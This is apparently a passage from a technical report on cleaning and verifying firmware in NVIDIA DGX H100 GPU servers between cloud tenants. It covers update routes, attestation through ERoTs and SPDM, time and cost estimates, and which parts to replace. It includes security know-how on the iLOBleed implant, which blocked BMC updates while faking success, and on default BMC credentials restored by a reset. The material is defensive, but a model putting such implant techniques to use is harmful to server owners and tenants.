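| Route | What it covers on a DGX H100 | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
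| Motherboard tray package | The 16 targets above and, since BMC version 26.11.10, three drive models | BMC |
| GPU tray package | The whole GPU tray, apart from the InfoROMs | BMC |
| mlxfwmanager | ConnectX-7 network devices | Server's operating system |
| Intel's update tool | Optional E810 network adapter | Server's operating system |
| Component package | TPM and the other drive models | BMC, followed by a reboot |
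| nvme-cli | Micron 7450 Pro drives with older firmware | Server's operating system |
| None in the standard steps | Internal ConnectX-7 bridge, onboard Intel Ethernet, FRU data | – |

Until recently, the component package covered every drive that the BMC could update. With BMC version 26.11.10, NVIDIA moved the Samsung PM1743, Kioxia CM7 and Micron 7450 Pro to the motherboard package, and the component package no longer works for them. An operator who updates the BMC and then runs an older script that uses the component package could leave most of the drives on their old firmware.

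The Micron drive needs firmware E2MU300 before the BMC can update it by the new route, but the July release table lists E2MU200 as the current version. A server that was fully up to date in July therefore needs one drive update through nvme-cli, run from the server's operating system, before the new route will work.

The network cards have their own update tool, mlxfwmanager, which reports an error even when every card updates correctly. It always fails to open the internal ConnectX-7 bridge, so NVIDIA's sample output ends with "One or more errors were encountered". Operators who get used to ignoring that line could miss a real failure. The H100 sample also lists only eight cards, apparently because NVIDIA trimmed it from the B200's output, but a DGX H100 has ten besides the bridge.

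Like flint, NVIDIA's mlxfwmanager now has an optional setting that skips cards already holding the target image. To rewrite such a card, the operator should leave this setting off and use the tool's force option.

Intel's tool for the E810 can't open the adapter on DGX OS 6 with a kernel older than 5.15.0-1112-nvidia, so the old firmware stays. NVIDIA's remedy is to update the kernel and reboot before trying again.

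On a B200, mlxfwmanager also updates the BlueField-3 cards' network firmware. It apparently doesn't update the cards' BMC or security chip, for which NVIDIA's BMC software manual gives separate update steps.

### Does the network update rewrite the option ROMs?

It probably does on a ConnectX-7, but NVIDIA's instructions aren't conclusive. In the sample output, each card's main firmware has both a current and an available version. The PXE and UEFI option ROMs have a current version, but their "Available" column shows "N/A". The tool then writes one item to each card, and the log calls that item the "Boot image component".

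The package may contain no option ROMs, in which case the old ones stay on the card. But the sample shows secure boot enabled on these cards, so it is more likely that the ROMs are part of the signed image and the tool doesn't list their versions.

An operator can test whether a firmware update rewrites a card's ROMs by updating one card to a release with newer ROMs and comparing the ROM versions before and after. If the versions change, the update rewrote the ROMs. If they stay the same, the operator should query the new image with flint to check whether it contains any ROMs.

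### When the new firmware starts running

Different components need different restarts. The table combines the list in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* with NVIDIA's instructions for the drives, the TPM and the ConnectX-7.

| Action | Components that start their new firmware |
|---|---|
| BMC reset | BMC |
| Server reboot | TPM and drives |
| Server power cycle through the BMC | UEFI, PCIe switches, retimers and GPU tray |
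| Removal of mains (AC) power | ERoTs, CPLDs and ConnectX-7 devices |

Removing mains power activates all the updated components, so it is the safest choice when an operator isn't sure what changed. NVIDIA's list doesn't include the power supplies, but unplugging them should activate their updates too.

After a ConnectX-7 update, the update tool prompts the operator to reboot the machine, but since firmware version 28.36.1010 a reboot hasn't loaded the new firmware properly. NVIDIA's workaround is to remove mains power. The H100 steps include only one removal of mains power, just before the network update, and then call only for reboots. An operator who follows them may finish with new firmware in the cards' flash and the old firmware still running. Unplugging the server again at the end would fix this.

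For drives on the component package, a finished update task may not mean that the drive has the new image. NVIDIA calls these updates "staged". The operator waits for the BMC to report 100%, reboots, and then checks the BMC's event log for a successful update. This order suggests that the BMC holds the image until the reboot and then passes it to the drive.

In one edition of the DGX steps, the operator removes mains power with a remote command that also restores the BMC's default settings. The reset should remove an account that a previous tenant added. It also returns the login to "admin" with the password "admin", so the operator has to set a new password immediately.

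### How Dell and Intel updates compare

Dell's servers have similar gaps. Updates from a Dell catalogue compare versions first, although an administrator can normally reinstall the same version by running an individual package. Dell's BMC, the iDRAC, can also keep earlier firmware for rollback, so older images may remain after an update.

Dell tells owners of the PowerEdge XE9680, its eight-GPU server, to search its support site for GPU firmware by GPU model. An administrator who updates only the BIOS and iDRAC therefore leaves the GPU firmware unchanged. For some GPU models, the installation instructions are a separate download.

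Activation can fail on Dell servers as well. BugZero, a site that collects vendors' bug reports, has republished a notice about GPU firmware updates followed by a virtual power cycle, which imitates unplugging the server. Two NVSwitches and a network controller for managing NVLink stayed on their previous versions. A physical power cycle worked. The notice attributes the fault to a limitation in the iDRAC and recommends a different Redfish command when the power cycle has to be done remotely.

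Intel's *UEFI System Update Package (SUP) Installation and Operation Instructions* (2026) lists the contents of the package for Intel's D50DNP family of server boards: the BIOS, management engine, BMC, CPLD and FRU data. Unlike NVIDIA's routine packages, this one includes FRU data, but it has nothing for drives, network cards or GPUs. The update program is a UEFI application, so the server has to start its existing UEFI firmware to replace it.

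## How can an operator tell that a store was rewritten?

An operator needs evidence from outside the suspect firmware, either from a security chip that signs a measurement of the stored code or from a programmer that reads the memory chip directly. A success message or version number alone isn't enough, because the suspect component often performs the write itself and reports the result, so altered firmware could skip the write and report success. In a DGX H100, roughly 44 of the 76 components with code have hardware that should be able to sign a measurement of that code. NVIDIA doesn't seem to document a signed measurement for the other 32.

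### Reflashing through suspect firmware

In *Securing physical hosts in hostile environments*, a December 2020 post to OpenStack's mailing list, Eric Miller asked how other operators secure physical servers that hostile customers may have used. Miller was considering Ironic for a public cloud but had found no proper way to return a server to its factory state between customers.

According to Ironic developer Julia Kreger (2020), a number of operators had publicly said that they reflash firmware in-band at every cleaning, hoping to remove anything malicious. Each had to write custom Ironic code for its own hardware and firmware versions. Some had also pressed their vendors for an out-of-band way to check the result.

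Jeremy Stanley, another OpenStack contributor, called in-band reflashing an incomplete solution because the only evidence of success comes from the firmware that may contain a backdoor (Stanley, 2020). That firmware could report that it had written exactly the supplied bits while reinserting the backdoor.

In an out-of-band update, the BMC sends the image, so an intruder in the server's operating system can't interfere. This helps only partly, because the receiving component usually still performs the write, and when the BMC updates itself, it is both the sender and the receiver.

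Miller suggested reflashing every chip between customers except those whose signatures match. Skipping a chip is safe only if something other than its own firmware checks the signature. Stanley replied that the organisations working on detection expected tampering to be extremely rare, so they planned no automatic repair. They could bill the customer for a manual recovery or for the hardware. That requires the provider to notice the tampering.

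### iLOBleed, an implant that faked its own removal

Attackers were already doing what Stanley described. iLOBleed was an implant in the firmware of the iLO 4, the BMC in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published an analysis of the implant on 28 December 2021. The company had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an attacker hid in the iLO to survive reinstalls, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021).

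The attackers added a module to the iLO's firmware and modified several existing ones. In the cases Amnpardaz saw, they set the implant to wipe the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system would later lose everything again.

It is unclear how the attackers got in. They may have exploited old iLO flaws over the network or come through the server's operating system, whose administrator can communicate with the iLO without logging in again. Unplugging the iLO's network cable would not have blocked the second route, as IT World Canada notes in its summary of the analysis.

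When an administrator tried to update the iLO, the implant blocked the update and simulated it. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz as saying the implant produced all the right messages and logs. It also displayed the new version number in the web console and elsewhere.

The console's appearance revealed the implant. HPE had redesigned the iLO's web pages between versions, but the implant still used the old design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a login page labeled version 2.55 but in the style of version 2.30. An administrator who knew what the real 2.55 page looked like could spot the fake. Amnpardaz expected the attackers to correct this mistake.

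Amnpardaz later released an open-source scanner. According to *What is iLO?*, a page on the company's Padvish product site, the scanner copies the iLO's firmware and compares it with a list of known images. This comparison is a much better check than looking at a login page, provided an implant can't alter the copy during extraction.

### HPE's reply, and what it means for current BMCs

HPE responded in January 2022 that the underlying flaw was CVE-2017-12542, which affects only iLO 4, and told customers to install its 2017 patch (HPE, 2022). The original bulletin, HPE (2017), covers versions before 2.53 and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 because a remote attacker could bypass the login and run code. The fake login page fits this account, since version 2.30 is older than the fix.

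The update protects an uninfected iLO 4 from that flaw but can't remove an existing infection, an Amnpardaz employee wrote in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum. The employee added that an attacker could downgrade a patched iLO 4 to a vulnerable version, infect it, and then make it look up to date. Gen10 servers, which have the iLO 5, can block downgrades, but the setting was off by default.

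The employee also said that attacks had affected fully patched Gen10 servers, though Amnpardaz had found the implant only on the iLO 4. The claim came without details of those attacks, so it is weak evidence against HPE's statement that the iLO 5 is unaffected.

The iLO 4 has no hardware root of trust, which is protected hardware that checks firmware at start-up. Eclypsium found 7,799 iLO devices on the public internet, about 95% of which were the iLO 3 or iLO 4. A BMC with a working start-up check, such as the one in a DGX H100, should block an implant like iLOBleed from running.

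These checks can have flaws too. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021), a talk at the Black Hat conference, lists earlier bugs that bypassed the iLO 5's secure boot and HPE's signature check on updates. Ivanov's more recent work on Supermicro boards provides similar evidence.

iLOBleed therefore proves that an implant can fake a firmware update convincingly, and that attackers have used one. It is much weaker evidence about how likely this is on a current GPU server. On a BMC without a start-up check, an operator who suspects an intrusion should give almost no weight to a successful update message. Cleaning such a BMC reliably takes external programming or a new board.

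### The NIST standard

NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, are a useful standard to judge a server against. Regenscheid sets out three kinds of requirement:

- **Protection.** The platform has to keep unauthorised changes out of its firmware, for example by authenticating every update.
- **Detection.** It has to detect unauthorised changes to firmware and critical data before it runs or uses them.
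- **Recovery.** It has to be able to restore both to a sound state, either when it detects corruption or when an authorised administrator orders it.

AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* notes that the requirements cover management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs as well as the BIOS.

Under the guidelines for detection, an attack that corrupts the firmware must not by itself defeat the mechanism that detects the corruption. The iLO 4 does not meet this requirement, because the infected firmware itself supplied the version number, the logs and the console pages.

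### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | Who or what supplies it | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version string | The component's firmware | The component reports the expected version | Altered firmware can report any version |
| Update log | The update tool and the component | The tool sent an image and the component reported success | Altered firmware can simulate the update |
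| Hash of contents read back through the component | The component's firmware | The returned contents match the vendor's image | Altered firmware can return a clean copy |
| Signed measurement | A separate security chip | The measured code matches the vendor's reference value | The security chip may have a flaw, or altered data may lie outside the measured area |
| Direct reading of the chip | A hardware programmer | The exact contents of that chip | Other chips, and memory inside controllers, remain unchecked |

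Version strings and logs help catch ordinary failures, such as a VBIOS update that a monitoring program blocked, but they are poor evidence of whether an intruder rewrote a store.

Reading the contents back is a real improvement only if the component's firmware isn't involved in the reading. Kreger made this point about drives and recalled that firmware was first shown faking such a check on a SATA disk.

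Reading the chip directly requires opening the server, and the contents can be hard to interpret because they include settings that differ between healthy machines. The vendor's download also may not match the chip byte for byte. According to NVIDIA's *Security*, the company encrypts DGX H100 firmware, so a technician may need a decrypted reference copy from NVIDIA or a chip from a known good server for comparison.

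Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a write took place, but an operator cleaning a server doesn't need that proof if trustworthy evidence shows that the stored code is right. To test the update process itself, the operator can install a different version and check that the measured hash changes.

### How an ERoT checks an image

An ERoT starts before the component it protects. It reads the component's flash, checks the firmware image's signature and lets the component start only if the check passes. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about the H100's roots of trust, the ERoT checks the firmware for that GPU's security processor, and permanent code inside the GPU then checks it again.

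According to the same thread, the ERoT "owns" the flash and controls updates to it. This largely removes Stanley's objection for these components, because the suspect firmware no longer solely controls both the write and the evidence of it.

NVIDIA's attestation guide for the GB200 switch tray describes two flash memories for each protected component, one with the active image and one with an inactive copy. An update overwrites the inactive copy, and the system authenticates the new image. After the new image starts successfully, it becomes the active one and is copied in the background to the other flash memory.

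Passing the signature check doesn't show which genuine image is present. To find that out, the operator needs a measurement.

The ERoT also runs its own firmware, which operators have to update. Dell reports that this update fails on the GPUs of its PowerEdge XE8640 when Secure Boot is on, because Linux then restricts direct access to PCI devices. Dell's remedy is to turn Secure Boot off, so the administrator should turn it back on afterwards.

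### What a signed SPDM measurement covers

SPDM is an industry standard for checking a device's identity and firmware. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange. The requester and the device first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The requester then obtains the device's certificates, sends it a random challenge and asks for signed measurements.

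On a GB200 switch tray, the BMC passes this exchange on to the operator:

1. The operator logs in to the BMC over Redfish and requests measurements from one ERoT, supplying a random number called a nonce.
2. The BMC forwards the request to the ERoT.
3. The ERoT signs its measurements together with the nonce. Only the ERoT has access to the private key.
4. The operator collects the result and checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads to NVIDIA.
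5. The operator compares the hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware release.

A compromised BMC could block the report, but it shouldn't be able to forge one. It could try to replay a report from before the intrusion, and the nonce guards against this. In NVOS, supplying a nonce is optional, and the BMC generates one if the operator doesn't. An operator who suspects the BMC should always supply a fresh nonce.

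The BMC might also pass on a genuine report from a different, healthy server. The ERoT's serial number is among the measurements, but NVIDIA's reference values omit it, and NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any measurement they omit. The operator therefore needs a separate record of which ERoT belongs in which server.

Each ERoT returns 64 measurements, of which 28 have reference values. They include hashes of:

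- the component firmware that started;
- the active and inactive copies of the component's firmware;
- the ERoT's own running firmware, and both of its stored copies;
- the fuses that block old versions and cancel old signing keys.

The hash of the inactive copy would reveal an altered backup even if its version number were right. This matters because background copying in NVIDIA's update process for a DGX may fail if both copies have the same version number. The reference values assume that background copying has finished, which can take a few minutes, so a mismatch straight after an update may be harmless.

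NVIDIA labels the hashes of the component's two stored copies "cached", which suggests that the ERoT doesn't recalculate them at each request. A power cycle before the request should reduce the risk of reading an outdated hash, though NVIDIA doesn't specify when the ERoT refreshes the hashes.

The firmware hashes, like the start-up check, do not cover most settings. The switch tray's TPM provides a separate signed report on the NVOS boot loaders and part of the UEFI configuration.

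### Which stores have signed measurements

NVIDIA's attestation documentation varies by product. The full list of ERoT measurements is in a guide to the GB200 switch tray. The forum thread confirms that an H100 GPU's ERoT can attest to its flash out-of-band, but NVIDIA's security page for the DGX H100 describes only a block on unsigned images and gives no attestation procedure. The table applies this evidence to the DGX H100 inventory.

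| Components in a DGX H100 | Number | Hardware that could sign a measurement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI and BMC | 2 | ERoT | Documented for the same kinds of part on the GB200 switch tray |
| VBIOS | 8 | The GPU, and its ERoT | Documented for the H100 GPU |
| NVSwitches and FPGA | 5 | ERoT | Documented for the same kinds of part on the GB200 switch tray |
| HMC and GPU tray PCIe switch | 2 | ERoT | Inferred from the names in the inventory |
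| ERoTs | 17 | The ERoT itself | Documented for the GB200 switch tray |
| ConnectX-7 | 10 | Probably a root of trust inside the card | NVIDIA lists the card as supporting SPDM |
| CPLDs, retimers, motherboard PCIe switches and power supplies | 20 | None documented | – |
| Drives | 10 | None documented | – |
| Onboard Ethernet and TPM | 2 | None documented | – |

For the first 44 components, an operator should ask NVIDIA for the procedure and reference values for the exact model. For the other 32, an operator mostly has to rely on forced rewrites, which have the weakness that Stanley described. These 32 may well meet the NIST requirements for protection, but nobody outside the manufacturers can confirm that they meet the requirements for detection.

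NVIDIA's network hardware is better documented. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as supported, and NVIDIA supplies the reference values. On a BlueField-3, the operator can request the measurements through the card's BMC.

A tenant can check an H100 GPU from the server's operating system. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes how the driver requests a signed report from the GPU's management processor and the tenant compares the report's driver and VBIOS measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Because the GPU reports on itself, this evidence is somewhat weaker than an ERoT's, but the permanent code inside the GPU makes it much stronger than a version string.

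A check can fail without tampering. NVIDIA warns that attestation may fail on Hopper GPUs running drivers r550.0 to r550.90.12 after a legitimate repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel, because the repair changes the GPU's measurements. Driver r550.127.05 recognises the change.

Drive makers can offer attestation too. A NIST guide to checking the integrity of computers lists a firmware attestation interface for Seagate's 18-terabyte Exos X18 hard drives. A DGX uses different drives, so a buyer would have to ask the makers of those drives for an equivalent.

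The best public evidence on CPLDs is usually about updates. Supermicro says that its BMC checks signatures and rollback numbers before it updates the BMC, BIOS or CPLD, and that it keeps two backup images for recovery. These measures help with protection and recovery, but they don't give an operator an independent measurement of what a CPLD now holds.

### Bolted, a tested design for checking servers between tenants

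In 2019, researchers from Boston University, Northeastern University and other institutions presented Bolted at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference. The system, which Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, checks each physical server before it joins a tenant's network:

1. Bolted moves the server to an isolated network, the "airlock", where it can't reach other servers.
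2. The server starts LinuxBoot, a small Linux-based replacement for much of the UEFI, either from its flash or over the network. It then downloads an attestation program.
3. The server's TPM signs hashes of the boot firmware and software, and a separate verifier compares them with a list of allowed values.
4. A server that passes joins the tenant's network. One that fails goes to a pool of rejected servers.

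A tenant can run the verifier, so it doesn't have to trust the provider's claim to have cleaned the server. LinuxBoot also compiles to identical bits every time, so the tenant can inspect the source code, build it and compute the expected hash.

Attestation added about 25% to the provisioning time. On a Dell R630 with LinuxBoot in its flash, provisioning took under three minutes without attestation and under four with it. With ordinary UEFI firmware, attestation, and disk and network encryption, it took about seven minutes. Foreman, a common provisioning tool, took 1.6 times as long as that without attestation or encryption.

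Bolted was fast partly because it started servers from network storage instead of copying a system to local disks. LinuxBoot also started in 40 seconds, compared with about four minutes for the UEFI. A GPU server that wipes and fills local drives takes much longer to prepare, so the same check should add a smaller percentage to the total time. But the prototype could attest only one server at a time, and it slowed down noticeably between 8 and 16 simultaneous starts. The servers in that larger test had no TPMs, so the researchers used emulated ones.

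Bolted's main limitation is that it checks only the firmware that the main processors run. It leaves out the BMC, the management engine, GPUs, network cards and drives, which account for nearly all the firmware stores in a DGX H100.

A TPM also depends on other code to measure the firmware and send it the hashes. Kreger noted that these measurements are hard to trust because that code may be malicious. An ERoT avoids this problem by reading the flash directly.

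### What operators can deploy now

When Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues published their work, Bolted was going into production for organisations that share a data centre and lend each other servers. In messages from 2020, Stanley mentioned a related effort, Elastic Secure Infrastructure, which was meant to detect altered firmware centrally through attestation. Red Hat has since added Keylime, Bolted's attestation software, to its Enterprise Linux.

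The hardware has changed more. In 2019, network cards and GPUs had no standard, working way to prove to an outside verifier which firmware they were running. NVIDIA's network devices now do this with SPDM. But De Freitas and colleagues wrote in 2026 that companies, including NVIDIA, were still designing and producing SPDM hardware, so support is probably patchy in a server with parts from many makers.

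Researchers have built a prototype UEFI that authenticates and measures every PCIe and USB device during start-up and refuses to use any that fail. In an emulated computer, these checks increased the firmware's instruction count by 13% and its processor cycles by 8%. On a real server, the prototype could detect an altered network card before the operating system starts, if the card supports SPDM.

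OpenPRoT's specification summarises the NIST requirements, but its own sections on resiliency still read "TBD". No cloud provider seems to have published a procedure for collecting signed measurements between tenants from every part of a GPU server that can produce them, or how long that takes.

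## How long does rewriting every store take, and what must be replaced?

An operator should allow about three hours to rewrite the firmware in one DGX H100. Writing firmware to the two trays takes roughly half of that, and the network cards, restarts and time without mains power take the rest. This does not cover every store, because some have no public update route and others have none that an operator can trust after an intrusion. In those cases, the operator can only replace the part.

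### The time for one server

The July 2026 release table from NVIDIA gives durations for 16 components on the motherboard tray and a single total for the GPU tray.

| Component | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| BMC | 24:44 |
| Motherboard CPLD | 18:15 |
| Six power supplies | 13:51 |
| Midplane CPLD | 13:31 |
| UEFI | 8:00 |
| Two retimers | 4:04 |
| Two PCIe switches | 1:17 |
| Two ERoTs | 1:08 |
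| **Motherboard tray, one after another** | **84:50** |
| GPU tray, in parallel | 11:11 |
| **Both trays** | **96:01** |

The two CPLDs take almost 32 minutes to rewrite, although they are among the simplest chips in the server. The GPU tray has 38 components with code but takes only 11 minutes, because the BMC updates them in parallel.

NVIDIA also lists a time of 68:35 for updating the motherboard tray in parallel, which saves only 16 minutes. Parallel updating helps much more on the newer B300, where it cuts the motherboard tray update from almost two hours to 39 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1*.

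An ordinary update from the March release would write only the BMC and UEFI on these two trays, which takes 32:44. Forcing a rewrite of everything else adds a little over an hour.

The table has no times for the network devices, drives or TPM, but NVIDIA estimates elsewhere that the ConnectX-7 devices take 30 minutes. Technicians also have to leave every power supply unplugged for five to six minutes, and the BMC then typically takes three minutes to come back online, but can take up to ten, according to NVIDIA. A full rewrite needs this power cycle twice, since the ConnectX-7 devices load their new firmware only after mains power has been off.

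These add up to between 142 and 158 minutes. The drives, the TPM, the second copies and several server restarts probably bring the total to about three hours. Installing an older version and then the current one, to make sure that both copies of the BMC and UEFI change, adds 33 minutes of writing.

### The time for 1,000 servers

Writing both trays on 1,000 servers takes about 1,600 machine-hours, or 12,800 GPU-hours with eight GPUs in each server. The whole procedure takes three hours per server, or 3,000 machine-hours and 24,000 GPU-hours in total. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the lost rent for the whole procedure is $48 per server.

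How long the job takes on the calendar depends on how many servers the operator updates at once.

| Servers updated at once | Both trays only | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 days | 125 days |
| 10 | 6.7 days | 12.5 days |
| 50 | 32 hours | 60 hours |
| 100 | 16 hours | 30 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.6 hours | 3 hours |

The lost GPU-hours are the same in every row, provided each server stays in use until its turn. Using larger batches finishes the whole job sooner but takes more of the cluster out of service at once.

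The method in NVIDIA's *Updating Multiple Systems* accepts a list of servers but updates them one after another, which would put a large cluster in the first row. Since version 2.0.5, NVIDIA's update tool can also update several servers in parallel, as *Parallel System Firmware Update* describes. The network cards still need separate automation because their update runs in each server's own operating system.

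Disconnecting mains power may limit how many servers can be rewritten at once more than the software does. On a DGX H100, somebody has to unplug six power supplies by hand, or the operator has to cut the power through an external power distribution unit (PDU). Suppose a technician needs two minutes to unplug and later reconnect one server's supplies. Doing this twice per server takes four minutes, so one technician can handle 15 servers an hour and needs 67 hours for all 1,000. If the full procedure takes three hours, that technician can keep up with about 45 servers at a time, and any more would have to wait.

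A PDU with remotely switchable outlets removes this limit. It should switch each server's outlets separately, since cutting power to a whole rack could also turn off network equipment that other servers need.

Rack-scale systems need extra time for their switch trays. NVIDIA lists ten minutes to update a switch tray's CPLDs, four for its BIOS and ten for its operating system. Updating a GB200 rack's nine switch trays one at a time would therefore take more than three and a half hours, not counting BMC updates.

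### Failed updates, lost settings and missing packages

NVIDIA warns that a heavy workload during a firmware update can leave a component unusable, so the operator has to stop user jobs, diagnostics and monitoring first. In a less serious failure that NVIDIA gives as an example, an update to the BMC's ERoT stopped at 98%, and the recommended fix is to try again.

NVIDIA doesn't seem to publish a failure rate for firmware rewrites. Even if only one rewrite in 10,000 disabled a part, an operator who rewrites 1,000 servers every week would break about five servers a year. Failed CPLD rewrites are probably the most worrying, because a server with a bad power-sequencing configuration may not start.

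Some updates also require an extra step or erase settings. A DGX H100 running either of the two oldest releases in NVIDIA's guide needs version 1.1.3 installed before version 24.09.1. An operator who skips that step has to perform a factory reset and then restore the BMC's accounts and other settings.

Intermediate firmware versions can be hard to get. Supermicro tells owners of H100 servers with GPU firmware older than 1.1.2 to install that version first, along with matching retimer firmware, and to ask technical support for the files. An operator who learns this while cleaning a cluster may have to wait for a reply.

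The problem is worse at a site with no internet connection, because somebody has to download each NVIDIA firmware package from the support portal and carry it in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Firmware*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends comparing a firmware file's hash with a trusted value before loading it. That value should arrive by a different route from the file, or an intruder who can replace one may be able to replace both.

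For a DGX H100, a disconnected site needs the three NVIDIA packages, the network firmware, the separate drive images and any intermediate versions. It also needs an up-to-date compatibility list, because firmware and driver compatibility can change, as Cisco warns buyers of one of its GPU servers. If the site uses attestation, it also needs the vendor's reference values for each firmware release.

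### When to rewrite

Rewriting firmware at every change of tenant doesn't require anyone to detect an intrusion first. It also reaches components that can't produce a signed measurement. After the Cloudborne vulnerability was disclosed, IBM promised to rewrite its BMC firmware at every change of tenant.

Whether the rewrite is worth the time depends mostly on how long tenants stay. Three hours is 0.4% of a 30-day rental, 1.8% of a week and 12.5% of a day. The lost time seems easy to justify for monthly rentals, but probably not for daily ones. The stronger objection to rewriting is that altered firmware may fake it, as iLOBleed did, so a provider that follows the routine could be overconfident in the result.

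Rewriting firmware only after a suspected compromise is much cheaper and exposes fewer healthy servers to a failed update. It also lets investigators copy the firmware before it is overwritten. This approach suits an organisation whose own staff are the only users and which can monitor the operating systems. A provider that rents out physical servers normally can't see what a tenant does inside them, and firmware implants are hard to notice anyway, so the approach is a poor fit there.

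A third policy is to attest the firmware at each change of tenant and rewrite whatever doesn't match. Attestation was quick in the Bolted experiments. Collecting dozens of reports from a GPU server would take longer, but probably minutes rather than hours. Some mismatches are harmless, so an operator should investigate before rewriting anything.

Attestation could replace only some of the rewriting, because only about 44 of the 76 components with code in a DGX H100 have hardware that should be able to sign a measurement. The others include some of the slowest to rewrite. The CPLDs, power supplies, retimers and PCIe switches on the motherboard tray take 51 of its 85 minutes. The GPU tray's eight retimers also lack a documented measurement, and rewriting them means sending the whole tray package. Attesting what can be attested and rewriting everything else would therefore save only 34 minutes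 on the two trays, plus the 30 minutes for the ConnectX-7 devices.

Automated version checks are useful for finding missed updates but not for finding tampering. NVIDIA's Mission Control software, for example, reads the firmware versions of a cluster's trays and switches and compares them with the expected ones.

For servers rented to strangers, it seems best for the provider to attest the 44 components at every change of tenant, starting with the BMC, and then force a rewrite of the firmware in the drives and the motherboard's PCIe switches. These have the most plausible routes to the server's memory. Rewriting the two switches takes little more than a minute, plus a power cycle. The CPLDs, retimers and power supplies could wait for scheduled maintenance or a suspected compromise. Waiting carries some risk, because an altered CPLD might interfere with a security chip, but it avoids most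 of the downtime.

### When official guidance calls for replacement

The US government's advice on ordinary reinstalls, CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host (CM0027)* (2025), tells organisations to check the clean image, wipe the system, reinstall it and apply patches, but it doesn't cover firmware.

CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), written for civilian federal agencies, lists "rebuilding hardware" among the steps for removing an intruder and requires it when the incident involves rootkits, a kind of malware that hides deep in a system. CISA's *Remove Known Malware (CM0030)* (2025) recommends rebuilding or replacing hardware when an infection is hard to remove, also citing rootkits as the example.

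Neither document explains which parts to replace or what rebuilding hardware involves. The rule is also too broad if read literally, because many rootkits are ordinary files on a disk that a full wipe removes. The rule makes the most sense for implants in flash memory, such as LoJax.

Attackers exploited a flaw in Barracuda's email security appliances. In 2023, Barracuda told customers to replace affected appliances whatever patches they had installed, and US agencies backed the advice. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) passed it on. According to ITPro's *FBI alerts Barracuda customers after ineffective patch*, Barracuda changed its recommendation after finding that it couldn't guarantee the malware's removal, and the FBI called the patches "ineffective". This is a precedent for replacing hardware because nobody could be sure it was clean, but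 it doesn't show that the malware had reached any firmware, and an email appliance costs far less than a GPU server.

### Which parts to replace

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has procedures for most of the server's components, but none for the FRU data or the InfoROMs. Other parts can be updated, but after an intrusion the operator can't verify that the update worked.

| Store | Why a rewrite may not be enough | What to replace |
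|---|---|---|
| Drive firmware | The drive performs the write and reports the result | The drive |
| Power supply firmware | No documented signed measurement | The power supply |
| CPLDs, retimers and PCIe switches | No documented signed measurement | The board that carries them |
| BMC without a start-up check | Altered firmware can fake an update | The motherboard, unless a technician can reprogram the chip directly |
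| Internal ConnectX-7 bridge and onboard Ethernet | No procedure in NVIDIA's standard steps | The board or module that carries them |
| Small microcontrollers on backplanes and panels | Not in NVIDIA's release table | The backplane or panel |
| InfoROMs and FRU data | No routine update | Usually nothing, because they hold data and an operator can check the important values |

The drives and power supplies are the easiest components to replace first. They make up 16 of the 32 components without a documented measurement, and technicians can replace them without discarding a board. Replacing a whole GPU tray because of a suspect retimer is much harder to justify, especially since nobody seems to have reported an implant in a retimer. An owner who suspects one should first ask NVIDIA whether its service staff can reprogram or verify the chip.

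The operator should clean or replace the BMC before fitting other new parts, because a compromised BMC could alter some of them. Replacement parts also carry their own firmware, and a part from a spares shelf may have come out of another suspect server. The operator should record each new part's serial number and firmware version, attest the part where possible, and keep the old part out of the spares pool.
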